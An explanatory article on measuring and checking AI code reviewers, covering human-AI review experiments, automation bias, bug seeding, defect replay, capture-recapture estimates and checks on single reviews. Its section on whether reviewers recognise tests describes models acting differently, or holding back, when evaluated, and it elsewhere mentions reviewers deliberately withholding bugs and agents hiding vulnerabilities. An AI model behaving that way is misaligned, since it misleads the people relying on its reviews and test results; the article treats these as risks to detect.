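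The researchers planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs. Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions. In one, they worked alone, and in another, they started from a ChatGPT review that they could edit. In a third, they started from a review that correctly described every planted issue. The researchers had written this review but presented it as the work of an AI.

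| | Alone | With ChatGPT's review | With a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. The developers found no more of the planted issues, which independent raters judged more severe. The reviews made no statistically significant difference to the developers' time or confidence.

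The unchanged 50% is the most surprising result. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers had found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%. Some planted issues were presumably hard for everyone, which would lower that figure. But this would fully explain the lack of improvement only if ChatGPT found no issues that the developers would have missed. More likely, the developers searched less when they had ChatGPT's review.

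The study is small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and some of its "serious" issues are not bugs. Most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or overly long methods. The two raters agreed only loosely on severity. The developers reviewed whole programs of 75 to 528 lines, which is easier in some ways than judging a change to a large system they know.

A stronger model would change the detection result. Developers who received the complete review kept practically all of its comments, so their final reviews usually contained every planted issue. The result on time may change less, because even with a complete and correct review, the developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. Some newer studies still use older models. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), for example, compares human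 reviewers with ChatGPT-4 Turbo.

### How correct comments can redirect attention

An AI review can draw a human reviewer's attention away from a bug even when all its comments are correct. Suppose a pull request changes two files, one that handles refunds and one that retries failed payments. The AI leaves three correct comments on the refund file. A human reviewer with 40 minutes spends 25 of them checking those comments, then skims the retry file and misses a bug that can charge a customer twice. Without the AI's review, the reviewer might have divided the time evenly and found the bug.

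In this example, checking the AI's comments takes time, and the lack of comments on the retry file makes it look as if the AI had checked that file and found it sound. A more accurate AI doesn't remove either effect, and the second may get stronger as people learn to trust the tool.

Tufano and colleagues found some evidence that developers who were given a review to start from tended to comment on the same code as each other. Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 407 for those who started from the complete review and 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. An individual review covered about as many lines in each condition, so the lower totals came from more overlap between reviews.

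Part of this overlap is automatic, because everyone who keeps a supplied comment marks the same lines. Developers with the complete review also added about 5.6 issues of their own on average, roughly as many as unaided developers reported beyond the planted ones. The evidence that correct comments made people search less is therefore weaker than the evidence from ChatGPT's incomplete reviews. But if two colleagues start from the same AI review, they will probably miss more of the same issues, and the second colleague will add less.

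Redirection can also help. In an earlier experiment with 85 participants, which Tufano and colleagues summarise, existing review comments led people to find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. The simplest way to keep this benefit is to have people read the code first and see the AI's review only after writing their own comments. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order but didn't test it. They expect reviewers to find more issues this way but save no time.

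### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than its reliability justifies. A code reviewer can show this bias by accepting a finding that the code contradicts, or by treating a lack of findings as proof that nothing is wrong. Rahman and colleagues summarise the underlying research in terms of calibration, meaning that people should rely on a system as much as its capabilities, the task and the available evidence justify. Someone who ignores a reliable system is also badly calibrated.

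Developers can reasonably read less of the code after an AI review if they know which errors the tool catches reliably. Suppose a team has measured its AI reviewer and found that it catches 95% of missing null checks but only 30% of timing errors. A developer on that team has good reason to stop looking for missing null checks and spend the time on timing errors. But approving a change to the payment system because the AI found no timing errors would be automation bias, since the tool misses most of them.

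The ChatGPT experiment is better evidence that AI reviews redirect developers' attention than that they cause automation bias. ChatGPT's reviews omitted more than half of the planted issues, so the developers may have relied on them too much. But the developers had no way to know how much ChatGPT missed, most of the comments they kept were valid, and their reviews identified as many planted issues as those of developers working alone. To establish bias, researchers would have to tell participants how often the AI misses each type of bug and see whether they adjust.

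### What happened at one company

Cihan and colleagues studied how an AI reviewer was introduced at Beko, a home-appliance manufacturer. Several of the researchers worked at Beko, one as a manager. The tool was based on Qodo's open-source PR-Agent and ran on a version of GPT-4 (they name both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4-32K). They analyzed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 from after the tool was introduced, with data up to September 2024.

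Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, meaning that they had made the suggested change. Human reviewers, meanwhile, left about as many comments as before, so the tool did not replace them on average. But the averages conceal very different projects:

| | Human comments per pull request, before and after | Average time to close, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.14 → 0.29 | 2h 48m → 4h 38m |
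| Project 2 | 0.37 → 0.08 | 6h 06m → 3h 07m |
| Project 3 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 20h 22m → 30h 51m |
| All three | 0.31 → 0.28 | 5h 52m → 8h 20m |

Project 2 looks most like a case of AI replacing human reviewers, because people commented far less and pull requests closed in half the time. The AI may have already raised what people would have said, or people may have stopped looking. The study can't distinguish the two because it didn't count the bugs that got through. It also had no comparison group, so something other than the AI could have caused the changes.

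One developer who answered the researchers' survey worried that reviewers might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it," which closely describes automation bias. A single response doesn't show how common the behaviour was. Human reviewers at Beko also commented little to begin with, leaving about one comment for every three pull requests.

### Critic models with and without people

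OpenAI had compared AI reviewers with human reviewers, and with teams of both, before either study appeared. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for training, because they may miss subtle errors.

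To produce training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. OpenAI asked them to use bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained the critic to write critiques that this model scored highly.

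CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular libraries. They acknowledge that some people could surely have outperformed the models.

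Contractors working in teams with CriticGPT started from its comments. These teams wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone, caught about as many bugs as critic models alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The contractors commonly kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Because they mostly filtered its comments, removing the contractors would have led to more false alarms but not many more missed bugs.

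This result supports Monperrus more than the other experiments do, but the contractors were in a poor position to add anything because they were judging single answers to programming questions, with no project history. CRBugBench's human comments came from people reviewing changes to established projects. Opus 5, a far stronger model than CriticGPT, still missed about a fifth of the bugs those people had caught.

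## Measuring a reviewer over many changes

Published recall figures describe other people's code, so a team that wants to know what its own reviewer misses has to measure it. Because the reviews don't record missed bugs, the team can plant bugs, rerun the reviewer on old changes whose bugs have since been found, or have two reviewers examine the same changes and use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many bugs both missed.

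### Planting known bugs

Harlan Mills of IBM described the first method in a 1972 technical report. As *Software Quality* explains it, one member of a test team secretly inserts a known number of faults and the others search for them. If they find 70 of 100 inserted faults, they have probably found about 70% of the program's own faults too. For an AI reviewer, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Collect bugs that resemble the team's own. The bug tracker is the best source. Take a mistake that someone has already fixed, and make the same kind of mistake in a different, recent change.
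2. Copy the repository to a server that can't push to the real one and holds no deployment credentials, so that no seeded bug can ship. Make two copies of each change, one with the bug and one without.
3. Write a test that fails on the seeded copy and passes on the clean one, and keep it where the reviewer can't see it.
4. Run the reviewer on all the copies in random order, with the same model, instructions and effort setting as in daily use. Start a new session for each copy.
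5. Give the reviews to someone who doesn't know which version of the reviewer wrote them. A seeded bug counts as found only if a finding describes that bug, and not merely the right file.

The test in step 3 matters because some edits don't change what the code does. Replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal" has no effect if the two values can never be equal, and a reviewer that ignores such an edit is right. Besides showing which findings concern the seeded bug, the clean copies let a team measure the share of clean changes that the reviewer approves. CRBugBench can't provide this share, and the team needs it to calculate how much an approval should raise confidence that a change is clean.

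Seeded bugs made by changing one symbol tend to look like typing errors. In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) instead replaced one word of the program's description at a time and had GPT-3.5 write code for the altered version. A team could change "refund orders cancelled within 30 days of delivery" to "within 30 days of purchase", have a model write the code, and show it to the reviewer with the original description. The code would be tidy and consistent but would count the 30 days from the wrong date.

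In a study of 29 short Java problems, tests that caught every bug made by editing the code directly missed more than 23% of the non-redundant bugs made from altered descriptions. The study measured tests, not reviewers, so it shows that these bugs are different but not that a reviewer would find them harder to catch. Altering descriptions can also produce bugs of omission, which benchmarks built from past fixes tend to lack.

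### How many seeded bugs are enough

Suppose the reviewer finds 36 of 50 seeded bugs, a recall of 72%. Another 50 bugs of the same kinds would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying recall:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed recall, n is the number of seeded bugs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.72 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 58% to 83%. The result is compatible with a reviewer that misses two bugs in five or one that misses about one in six.

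Fifty seeded bugs are therefore far too few to detect a moderate decline. If the next version of the reviewer finds 31 of 50, its recall has apparently fallen by ten points, to 62%, but its interval runs from 48% to 74% and overlaps heavily with the first. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with two separate sets of bugs, each set needs about this many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

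The 1.96 limits the chance of a false signal to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 72% to 62%, n is about 345, roughly seven times the original 50.

The team needs fewer seeded bugs if both versions review the same ones, because differences in difficulty between bugs then cancel out. The last column assumes that the new version also finds some bugs that the old version missed, equal to 5% of all the seeded bugs. The team would need more bugs to test a less consistent reviewer.

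| Fall in recall from 72% | Bugs per version, separate sets | Bugs in total, same set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,325 | 470 |
| 10 points | 345 | 155 |
| 15 points | 155 | 85 |
| 20 points | 90 | 55 |

These numbers assume that each bug is an independent test. Ten bugs in one very large pull request are not independent, because a reviewer that stops halfway through misses several at once. Running the reviewer five times on the same 50 bugs shows how much the results vary by chance, but it doesn't provide 250 independent tests.

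Results can vary widely between runs of the same model. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had one model write tests for the same program five times and counted how many planted bugs each set of tests caught. The counts were 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65. Writing tests is a different task from reviewing, but a team should still run its current reviewer twice before comparing it with a new one.

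### Seeded bugs are usually easier

The oldest objection to seeding is that people can't plant bugs like the ones they make by accident. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1984 argument by Musa and colleagues that seeded defects are much easier to find than real ones. The comparisons described earlier suggest that the same is true for AI reviewers.

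This would invalidate Mills's calculation. Suppose the reviewer that found 36 of 50 seeded bugs (72%) also found 18 real bugs in the same changes. If its recall on real bugs is also 72%, the changes contained 18 / 0.72 = 25 real bugs, and it missed seven. If its recall on real bugs is only 40%, the changes contained 18 / 0.40 = 45 real bugs, and it missed 27.

A team can make seeded bugs harder to find by planting them in real changes of ordinary size and by including some whose effects appear only in another file. It could also discard any bug that its current reviewer finds every time, but the remaining bugs would all be ones that version sometimes misses, so a new version would look better than it is. Seeded bugs are more useful for comparing two versions of a reviewer than for estimating how many real bugs either one misses. Even a comparison can mislead if one version is better only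 at easy bugs, so the team also needs to test with some real bugs.

### Replaying escaped defects

An escaped defect is a bug that passed review and was found after the change was merged. To replay one, the team finds the pull request that introduced it, restores the repository to that point, and has the reviewer examine the change as if it were new.

SZZ, the git blame tracing behind CRBugBench, is the usual way to find the pull request that introduced a bug. It is named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. The team lists the lines that the fix changed or deleted, runs git blame on them in the version just before the fix, and looks up the pull request behind each resulting commit. If there are several pull requests, Yang and colleagues choose the one that accounts for the largest share of the lines.

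Suppose a fix in July changes one line of a retry loop. A pull request in March introduced the mistake, but another in May re-indented the whole file, so git blame attributes the line to the May pull request. The replay then tests whether the reviewer can find the bug in a change that only affected indentation. Git can ignore changes in spacing and skip listed commits, which solves this case, but that doesn't help if the May pull request renamed a variable on the same line.

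SZZ also fails when the line was correct at first. A function that can't handle an empty list is harmless as long as every caller passes a non-empty one. If a later pull request adds a caller that passes an empty list, that pull request introduced the bug, but SZZ identifies the one that added the function. And if a fix only adds lines, git blame has nothing to trace. In CRBugBench, 10,784 bug fixes yielded only 8,846 pairs of fix and suspected cause, before any check of whether the suspected causes were correct.

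If the fix came with a test, the team can instead use git bisect, which runs the test on older versions, halving the search range each time, until it finds the first version that fails. It works for bugs caused by missing lines, and reformatting doesn't affect it, but the old versions have to build and the test has to run on them. Either way, a person should check each result. Yang and colleagues asked whether their bugs were concrete defects and whether a reviewer could have detected them from the material available. The second question is easy to forget. For example, a reviewer in March could not have known that a supplier would change its payment interface in June.

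### Why escaped defects alone mislead

A team that reruns its reviewer only on escaped defects is testing it on bugs it failed to stop the first time. The results don't estimate overall recall, and they can make an unchanged reviewer seem to improve.

Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of 100 bugs. About 50 escape review. When the team reruns the same reviewer on those 50, the reviewer finds about 25 by chance. If the team had changed the prompt before the rerun, it might credit the new prompt with catching half of the escaped bugs. The test leaves out the bugs that the reviewer caught the first time, so nobody notices that the reviewer would now miss about 25 of those.

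The team can correct this by including bugs that reviewers caught before merge and authors then fixed, as CRBugBench does. For these bugs, it should restore the version the reviewer saw, because the merged version no longer contains the bug. It should report the two groups separately, since their proportions depend on how good past review was.

### Keeping the answer out of the replay

The repository's history may show the reviewer the later fix, so the copy must contain no commits, branches or tags from after the change. Linked issues can also reveal that the change was faulty if someone later added a comment such as "this caused the outage". An agent with internet access may find the fix online, so the team should block that access during the replay.

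The team's own review instructions can also contain the answer, because someone may have added a line such as "always check that retry loops have a limit" after an outage. A replay with those instructions tests whether the reviewer can follow a hint. Yang and colleagues suggest that future review agents could build a memory from past incidents, which would help with new bugs but make it harder to replay old ones fairly.

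It is harder to rule out that the model saw the fix in training. For public code, the safest choice is to use only bugs whose fixes appeared after the model's training cut-off. This leaves few bugs for a new model, and the usable set changes with every release. Private code is less likely to be in the training data. A team can compare recall on bugs fixed before and after the cut-off, but older bugs may also be easier, so it should run an older model on the same two groups. If only the newer model does unusually well on bugs fixed between the two models' cut-offs, a likely reason is that it saw those fixes in training.

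### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The third method, capture-recapture, can be used on this week's changes. It doesn't require planting bugs, as seeding does, or waiting for real ones to surface, as replay does. The method and its name come from biology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

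Suppose reviewer A finds 24 real bugs in a batch of changes, reviewer B finds 20, and 12 are the same. B found half of A's bugs. If B finds half of all bugs, its 20 must be half of a total of 40:

Estimated total = (A × B) / shared = (24 × 20) / 12 = 40

Together the two found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different bugs, so an estimated eight were found by neither.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, points out that seeding is a version of the same calculation. The person who plants the bugs takes the place of reviewer A. Briand and colleagues trace the use of two real testers to a 1973 proposal by Basin. Eick, Loader and colleagues were among the first to apply capture-recapture to inspections, in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992).

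To use the method on AI reviews, a team should have the two reviewers work without seeing each other's comments. Someone then checks every finding, removes the false alarms, and merges findings that describe the same bug in different words. Six false alarms left in A's list would raise the estimate from 40 bugs to 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Failing to match two descriptions of the same bug also inflates the estimate, because it reduces the overlap.

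Even with perfect checking, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had both found 11 of the same bugs instead of 12, the estimated number that neither found would be almost 11. With 13 in common, it would be about six. For the original numbers, an approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 32 to 48, so the reviewers may have missed between zero and 16 bugs. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) argue for reporting such intervals instead of a single estimate in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*.

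### How shared blind spots hide bugs

The formula assumes that A's chance of finding a bug is independent of B's. Suppose the batch contains 60 bugs, and 20 of them depend on knowledge that neither reviewer has. Among the other 40, A finds 24, B finds 20 and they share 12. The estimate is still 40, because the 20 bugs that neither reviewer can find affect none of the three counts. The reviewers missed 28 bugs rather than the estimated eight, and A's recall is 40% rather than the estimated 60%.

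The error grows with the overlap. Let a and b be the two reviewers' recall, and let C be the share of bugs that both find minus the share they would both find if they were independent, which is ab. Then, apart from chance:

Estimated total = true total × ab / (ab + C)

If some bugs are easy for both reviewers and others hard for both, C is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, a is 0.4, b is 0.33 and 0.2 of the bugs are found by both reviewers, so the fraction is 0.133 / 0.2, or two thirds.

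Song's experiment, described earlier, can be used to check the formula because the number of errors was known. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so the formula estimates 102 errors in total, including 17 that both models missed. There were actually 150, and both models missed 65. Most of the texts weren't code, but a team relying on this estimate would have thought the review nearly complete.

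Human inspectors have the same problem. Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on NASA professionals' inspections of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator was satisfactory, and the best one for three inspectors was typically 27% too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates and proposed correcting them with a factor based on experience. Padberg called the existing estimates far too unreliable in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections* (2002).

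Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, k reviewers find D different bugs, and f of those bugs are found by only one reviewer:

Estimated total = D + f (k − 1) / k

If four reviewers find 32 bugs between them, and 12 of those were found by only one reviewer, the estimated total is 32 + 12 × 3/4 = 41 bugs. Many bugs found by only one reviewer suggest that there are others that no reviewer found.

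This formula works better with a person and an AI reviewer working separately than with four runs of the same AI reviewer, because a person and an AI tend to miss different kinds of bug. A bug that the model can't detect will be missing from all four runs. The result then estimates how many bugs that model would find after many runs, which may be far fewer than the changes contain.

The estimate can also be too high, for example when one reviewer looks only for security faults and the other only for slow code, so they find few of the same bugs. For two general reviewers, though, the estimate is best read as a minimum. Even if it is only two missed bugs, many more may remain, and an estimate of 30 is a good reason to worry.

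### Whether the reviewer recognises the test

A reviewer that can tell seeded changes from ordinary ones might work harder on the seeded ones, which would inflate its recall, or it might hold back, as discussed earlier. In either case, the test would measure only how the reviewer behaves when tested.

Models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated the two with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work. The study used models that are now old, and it didn't test whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour. It also didn't test seeded bugs in a company's own code, which may be harder to recognise than a public benchmark.

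Many signs of a test are easy to remove. Seeded changes shouldn't come from an account called "audit", sit on a branch called "seed-17" or arrive with no commit history. Isolation is harder to hide, because a copy without network access or the usual services may look like a test. The team can supply realistic stand-ins for the missing services, but it shouldn't weaken the isolation.

The team can then test whether the model recognizes seeded changes. In a separate session, it gives the same model an equal mixture of seeded and ordinary changes and asks which ones someone has tampered with. A score near 50% is mildly reassuring. A high score is harder to interpret, since the model may pick out the seeded changes by finding their bugs. The clean copies avoid this problem because they have the same setting but no planted bug. If the model can tell them from ordinary changes, something about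 the set-up reveals the test.

A team can use the reviewer's logs to check whether it behaves differently in tests, by comparing how many files it opens and how often it runs code on clean test copies and on ordinary changes of similar size. If it typically takes 35 steps on the copies and 17 on ordinary changes, its recall in tests probably overstates its recall at work. If the logs are similar for both, the reviewer may still recognise the tests, but a large effect on its recall is less likely.

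Reviews written during normal work are the best protection against a reviewer that behaves differently when it recognises a test, because there was no test to recognise. If the team keeps these reviews, it can check them against every bug found later, whether or not the reviewer reported it. This check is slow and misses bugs that nobody finds, but it is worth doing because it can expose a gap between test results and normal work. A reviewer that finds 80% of bugs in replays of past changes but reported only 50% of the same bugs in its original reviews needs investigating.

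### After a change of model or prompt

A recall figure applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, effort setting and harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools). If any of these changes, the old figure no longer describes the reviewer in use.

The harness is easy to overlook, but it can affect both a reviewer's cost and its detection. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in two harnesses, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and Anthropic's Claude Code. It launched an average of nine helper agents per review in Claude Code and none in the Copilot tool. Claude Opus 4.8 had hardly used helpers in Claude Code, so a team that upgraded to Opus 5 there and changed nothing else would have seen its costs jump. Opus 5 also had better detection in the Copilot tool.

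Old results remain partly useful if the team has kept the bugs and the reviews. After each change, the team can run the new version on the same bugs and count how many only the old version found and how many only the new one found. These two counts matter more than the net result. If the new version finds 20 bugs that the old one missed but misses 12 that the old one found, it has a net gain of eight, but the team should look at what the 12 have in common before it switches.

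The team should also look for faults in the test itself. Otterson compared pairs of models, one writing tests and the other trying to improve them. In an early analysis, mixing models from different companies appeared to have an enormous advantage, with a calculated probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵ of arising by chance. In fact, a limit on reply length had silently cut off the more verbose model's replies. Otterson discloses that an AI assistant drafted the paper, but the mistake is plausible in any comparison of this kind. A sudden fall in recall after an update may mean only that long reviews now get cut off, so the team should first check for truncated replies, failed tool calls and timeouts.

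Vendors sometimes change a model or prompt without telling customers, so the team also needs a regular check. It might test the reviewer on 20 seeded bugs every week and investigate if it finds nine or fewer. A reviewer with 72% recall would score that low in about 1% of weeks. If recall fell to 40%, the check would trigger an investigation in about three weeks out of four, but if it fell only to 62%, the check would do so in just 9% of weeks. The weekly check can therefore catch a large drop in recall, but the team still needs the larger set to detect smaller ones.

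The team should replace some of the bugs over time and keep a separate group that nobody uses to adjust the prompt. Otherwise, people will tune the prompt until it does well on the familiar bugs. Liu and Gao's warning to distrust tool results applies here too, because much of the gain may disappear on new code.

### Finding a selective weakness

An overall recall of 72% can conceal a serious gap. Suppose the team expands its test to 200 seeded bugs and the reviewer finds 144 of them:

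| Type of bug | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | 54 of 60 | 90% | 80% to 95% |
| Wrong condition | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| Security fault | 32 of 40 | 80% | 65% to 90% |
| Timing error | 13 of 40 | 33% | 20% to 48% |

The timing errors clearly stand out, so the team can send changes that involve several processes to a person. The differences among the other three types are too uncertain to justify ranking them.

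Recall should be broken down by severity, because a reviewer could find most bugs while missing the most severe ones. Two severity levels are better than four. When Yang and colleagues compared a model's severity labels with their own, kappa was 0.64 on the four-level scale but 0.90 after they merged critical with high and medium with low. With finer labels, some apparent differences in recall would come from disagreement about the labels.

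Breaking results down by author can show whether the reviewer is lenient towards a particular coding agent. But if the agent writes larger changes than people do, the reviewer will probably miss more bugs in them for that reason alone. To make the comparison fair, the team can plant the same types of bug in changes of similar size, or use regression to adjust for size and visibility, as Yang and colleagues did. If a gap remains, the team can change only the author's name on identical code to see whether the name is responsible.

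Striking results from small groups of samples are weak evidence. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, four of the five models found none of the performance bugs, and the paper treats this as a blind spot. But only 16 of its 150 samples concerned performance. If each had one such bug, a model that found none could have a true recall as high as 19%, which is still poor.

The chance of a false signal also grows with the number of breakdowns. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons in which there is no real difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false signal in each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that divides 200 seeded bugs by five types of bug, two levels of severity and four groups of authors has 40 combinations, with an average of five bugs in each. It will almost certainly find a combination in which the reviewer seems to fail.

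The Bonferroni method deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result counts only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, is below 0.0025. This prevents most false signals but also hides many real weaknesses. Yang and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false signals to 5% of those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20 and so on. It then accepts every result up to the last one below its limit.

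Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.004, 0.006, 0.03 and 0.04. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the procedure accepts the first three. Bonferroni would accept only the first, and a team that made no correction would accept all five.

The team can retest the two doubtful results by planting new bugs of just those types, perhaps 60 of each. With that many bugs and only two comparisons, a real weakness has a good chance of showing up again, and a false one will usually disappear.

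## Checking a single review

Test results over many changes don't show whether one particular approval is sound. Take an invented shop whose customers can download their invoices:

```python
def download_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.get_invoice(invoice_id)
    if invoice.owner_id != user.id:
        raise Forbidden()
    return render_pdf(invoice)
```

Another function, which emails invoices, repeats most of these lines. A coding agent moves the shared code into a helper:

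```python
def get_pdf(inv_id):
    return render_pdf(db.get_invoice(inv_id))

def download_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    return get_pdf(invoice_id)
```

A code change is described as "Remove duplicated invoice code. No change in behaviour." But it also removes the check that a customer owns the invoice, so any logged-in customer can now download anyone's invoice by changing the number in the web address. The existing tests still pass because they only cover customers downloading their own invoices. The AI reviewer approves the change and leaves two comments suggesting that `get_pdf` be renamed to `get_invoice_pdf` and `inv_id` to `invoice_id`.

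Both of the review's suggestions are sensible, but it doesn't mention the missing check. The reviewer may have been unable to notice the problem, not looked for it, noticed it and dropped it, or deliberately withheld it, and the review looks the same in all four cases. Someone deciding whether to merge can investigate further, starting with steps that take a minute or two and moving on to slower ones if the change is risky enough.

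### Reading the review and its log

A person checking a review should first confirm that it took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that has one company's model review another's work. A scan of the tool found that it could count a cancelled review as completed. A program can also exit without an error even if it reviewed nothing, so they should look for the model's output and check that it refers to the latest version of the change.

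A review's comments can contradict its verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, the three Claude models accepted wrong patches in 290 reviews, and 111 of those reviews described the defect that made the patch wrong. A team that looked only at the verdict would have missed the warning. Language models classified whether each review described the defect, and no person checked the results. Some of the acceptances may also have been reasonable, because the issue didn't clearly require the behaviour that the patch got wrong.

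The invoice review contains no such warning, so the next step is to read the log of files opened and commands run. Before doing so, the person should mark the risky parts of the change, which here are the deleted condition, the new helper and everything that calls the helper. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues for focusing effort this way because every line a model writes looks equally confident. The framework draws on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43, but it is an untested proposal for future tools.

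Suppose the log shows that the agent read the diff, searched for uses of `get_pdf` and ran the test suite. The diff included the deleted condition, so the agent had access to it, but it never tried to download an invoice as the wrong customer.

*CyberDual* (Chenyuan Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on vulnerabilities that other agents had hidden on purpose. Reviewers tended to miss a vulnerability when they had not read the lines containing it or run the changed code, and running the project's own test suite didn't help. The researchers screened many features of the reviews, so they treat these associations as exploratory.

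A gap in the log is much stronger evidence of a bad review than a complete log is of a good one, since agents in CRBugBench usually opened the faulty file and still missed many of the bugs. A short log does not necessarily mean a worse review. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 approved 18 of the Django patches without recording any reasoning, and six of them (33%) were wrong, compared with 31 of the 52 (60%) it approved after reasoning. It probably skipped the reasoning on easier patches.

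### Asking about specific failures

The person can next ask the reviewer, "Can a customer download an invoice that belongs to someone else?" If the reviewer answers yes and points to the deleted condition, it can understand the bug, but it may not have noticed the bug during the review. The question reveals part of the diagnosis, as in Vagabond Research's informal trials.

If the reviewer answers no, the person should ask which line prevents the download. The new code has no such line, so any line the reviewer cites is wrong, and the person can check it in seconds. Asking the same question about the old code also helps, because a reviewer that answers yes for both versions is probably reacting to the question rather than the code.

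This check depends on somebody thinking of the right question. For a refactor, one question works even if nobody suspects a particular bug: "For each condition this change deletes, where does the new code enforce it?" Models may need this prompt. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models original documents, including GitHub pull requests, along with edited copies, and asked what was missing. The models did poorly, even though a simple program could solve the task. Those models are now old, and a diff marks deleted lines, so a current reviewer probably notices deletions more often, but it still has to work out that a deletion matters.

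### Running the review again

A second review should start in a new session, since asking for another review in the same session gave worse results in Song's experiment. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) estimates that a fresh review of a single piece of work takes only about 5,000 tokens, while the session that produced the work typically takes over 50,000. An agent that searches a whole repository will use more tokens for its review.

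The significance of a changed verdict depends on how much the reviewer's verdicts normally vary. When Claude Opus 5.5 repeated 20 of its Django reviews at high effort, no verdict changed, though with so few repeats the true rate of change could be as high as 16%. In *VeeReview* (2026), the smaller model qwen3:32b scored 19 pull requests three times each and gave only five of them the same overall score every time. Some of the difference arises because a score can take more values than an accept-or-reject verdict.

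If the second run reports the missing ownership check, the model can find the bug in this change, but the result doesn't explain why the first run left it out.

If someone reruns a review that found nothing and the second run also finds nothing, they have learned little. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) removed 141 agreed decisions from 47 software design documents and had Claude Opus review each document three times. The model noticed 79 of the omissions in every run, 19 in some runs and 43 in none. These counts imply that a rerun would notice only about 12% of the omissions that an earlier run missed.

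The problem was mostly missing information. When Farrag also supplied a scripted conversation that contained the decisions, the same model caught 85% of the instances it had always missed. The model was reviewing design documents, not code, but a code reviewer is likely to have the same limit if it isn't given the rule for who can download an invoice.

Repeated reviews can all make the same mistake. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, all five AI reviews of one function questioned an assumption about sorting and declared the code correct, although it used the wrong interpolation method. Nothing in the code showed which method was right.

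A finding that disappears on a rerun is more doubtful, but it could still be real. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each of its model set-ups five times on the same code. Of the known vulnerabilities that a model found at least once, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the findings that matched no known vulnerability, about half appeared only once. Snyk's own product supplied the list of known vulnerabilities, so some of the unmatched findings could be real bugs that the product missed. A second pass is therefore better for adding findings than for removing them. In 24 paired comparisons in *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a second pass lost nothing that the first had caught, but the sample was too small to establish how much it added.

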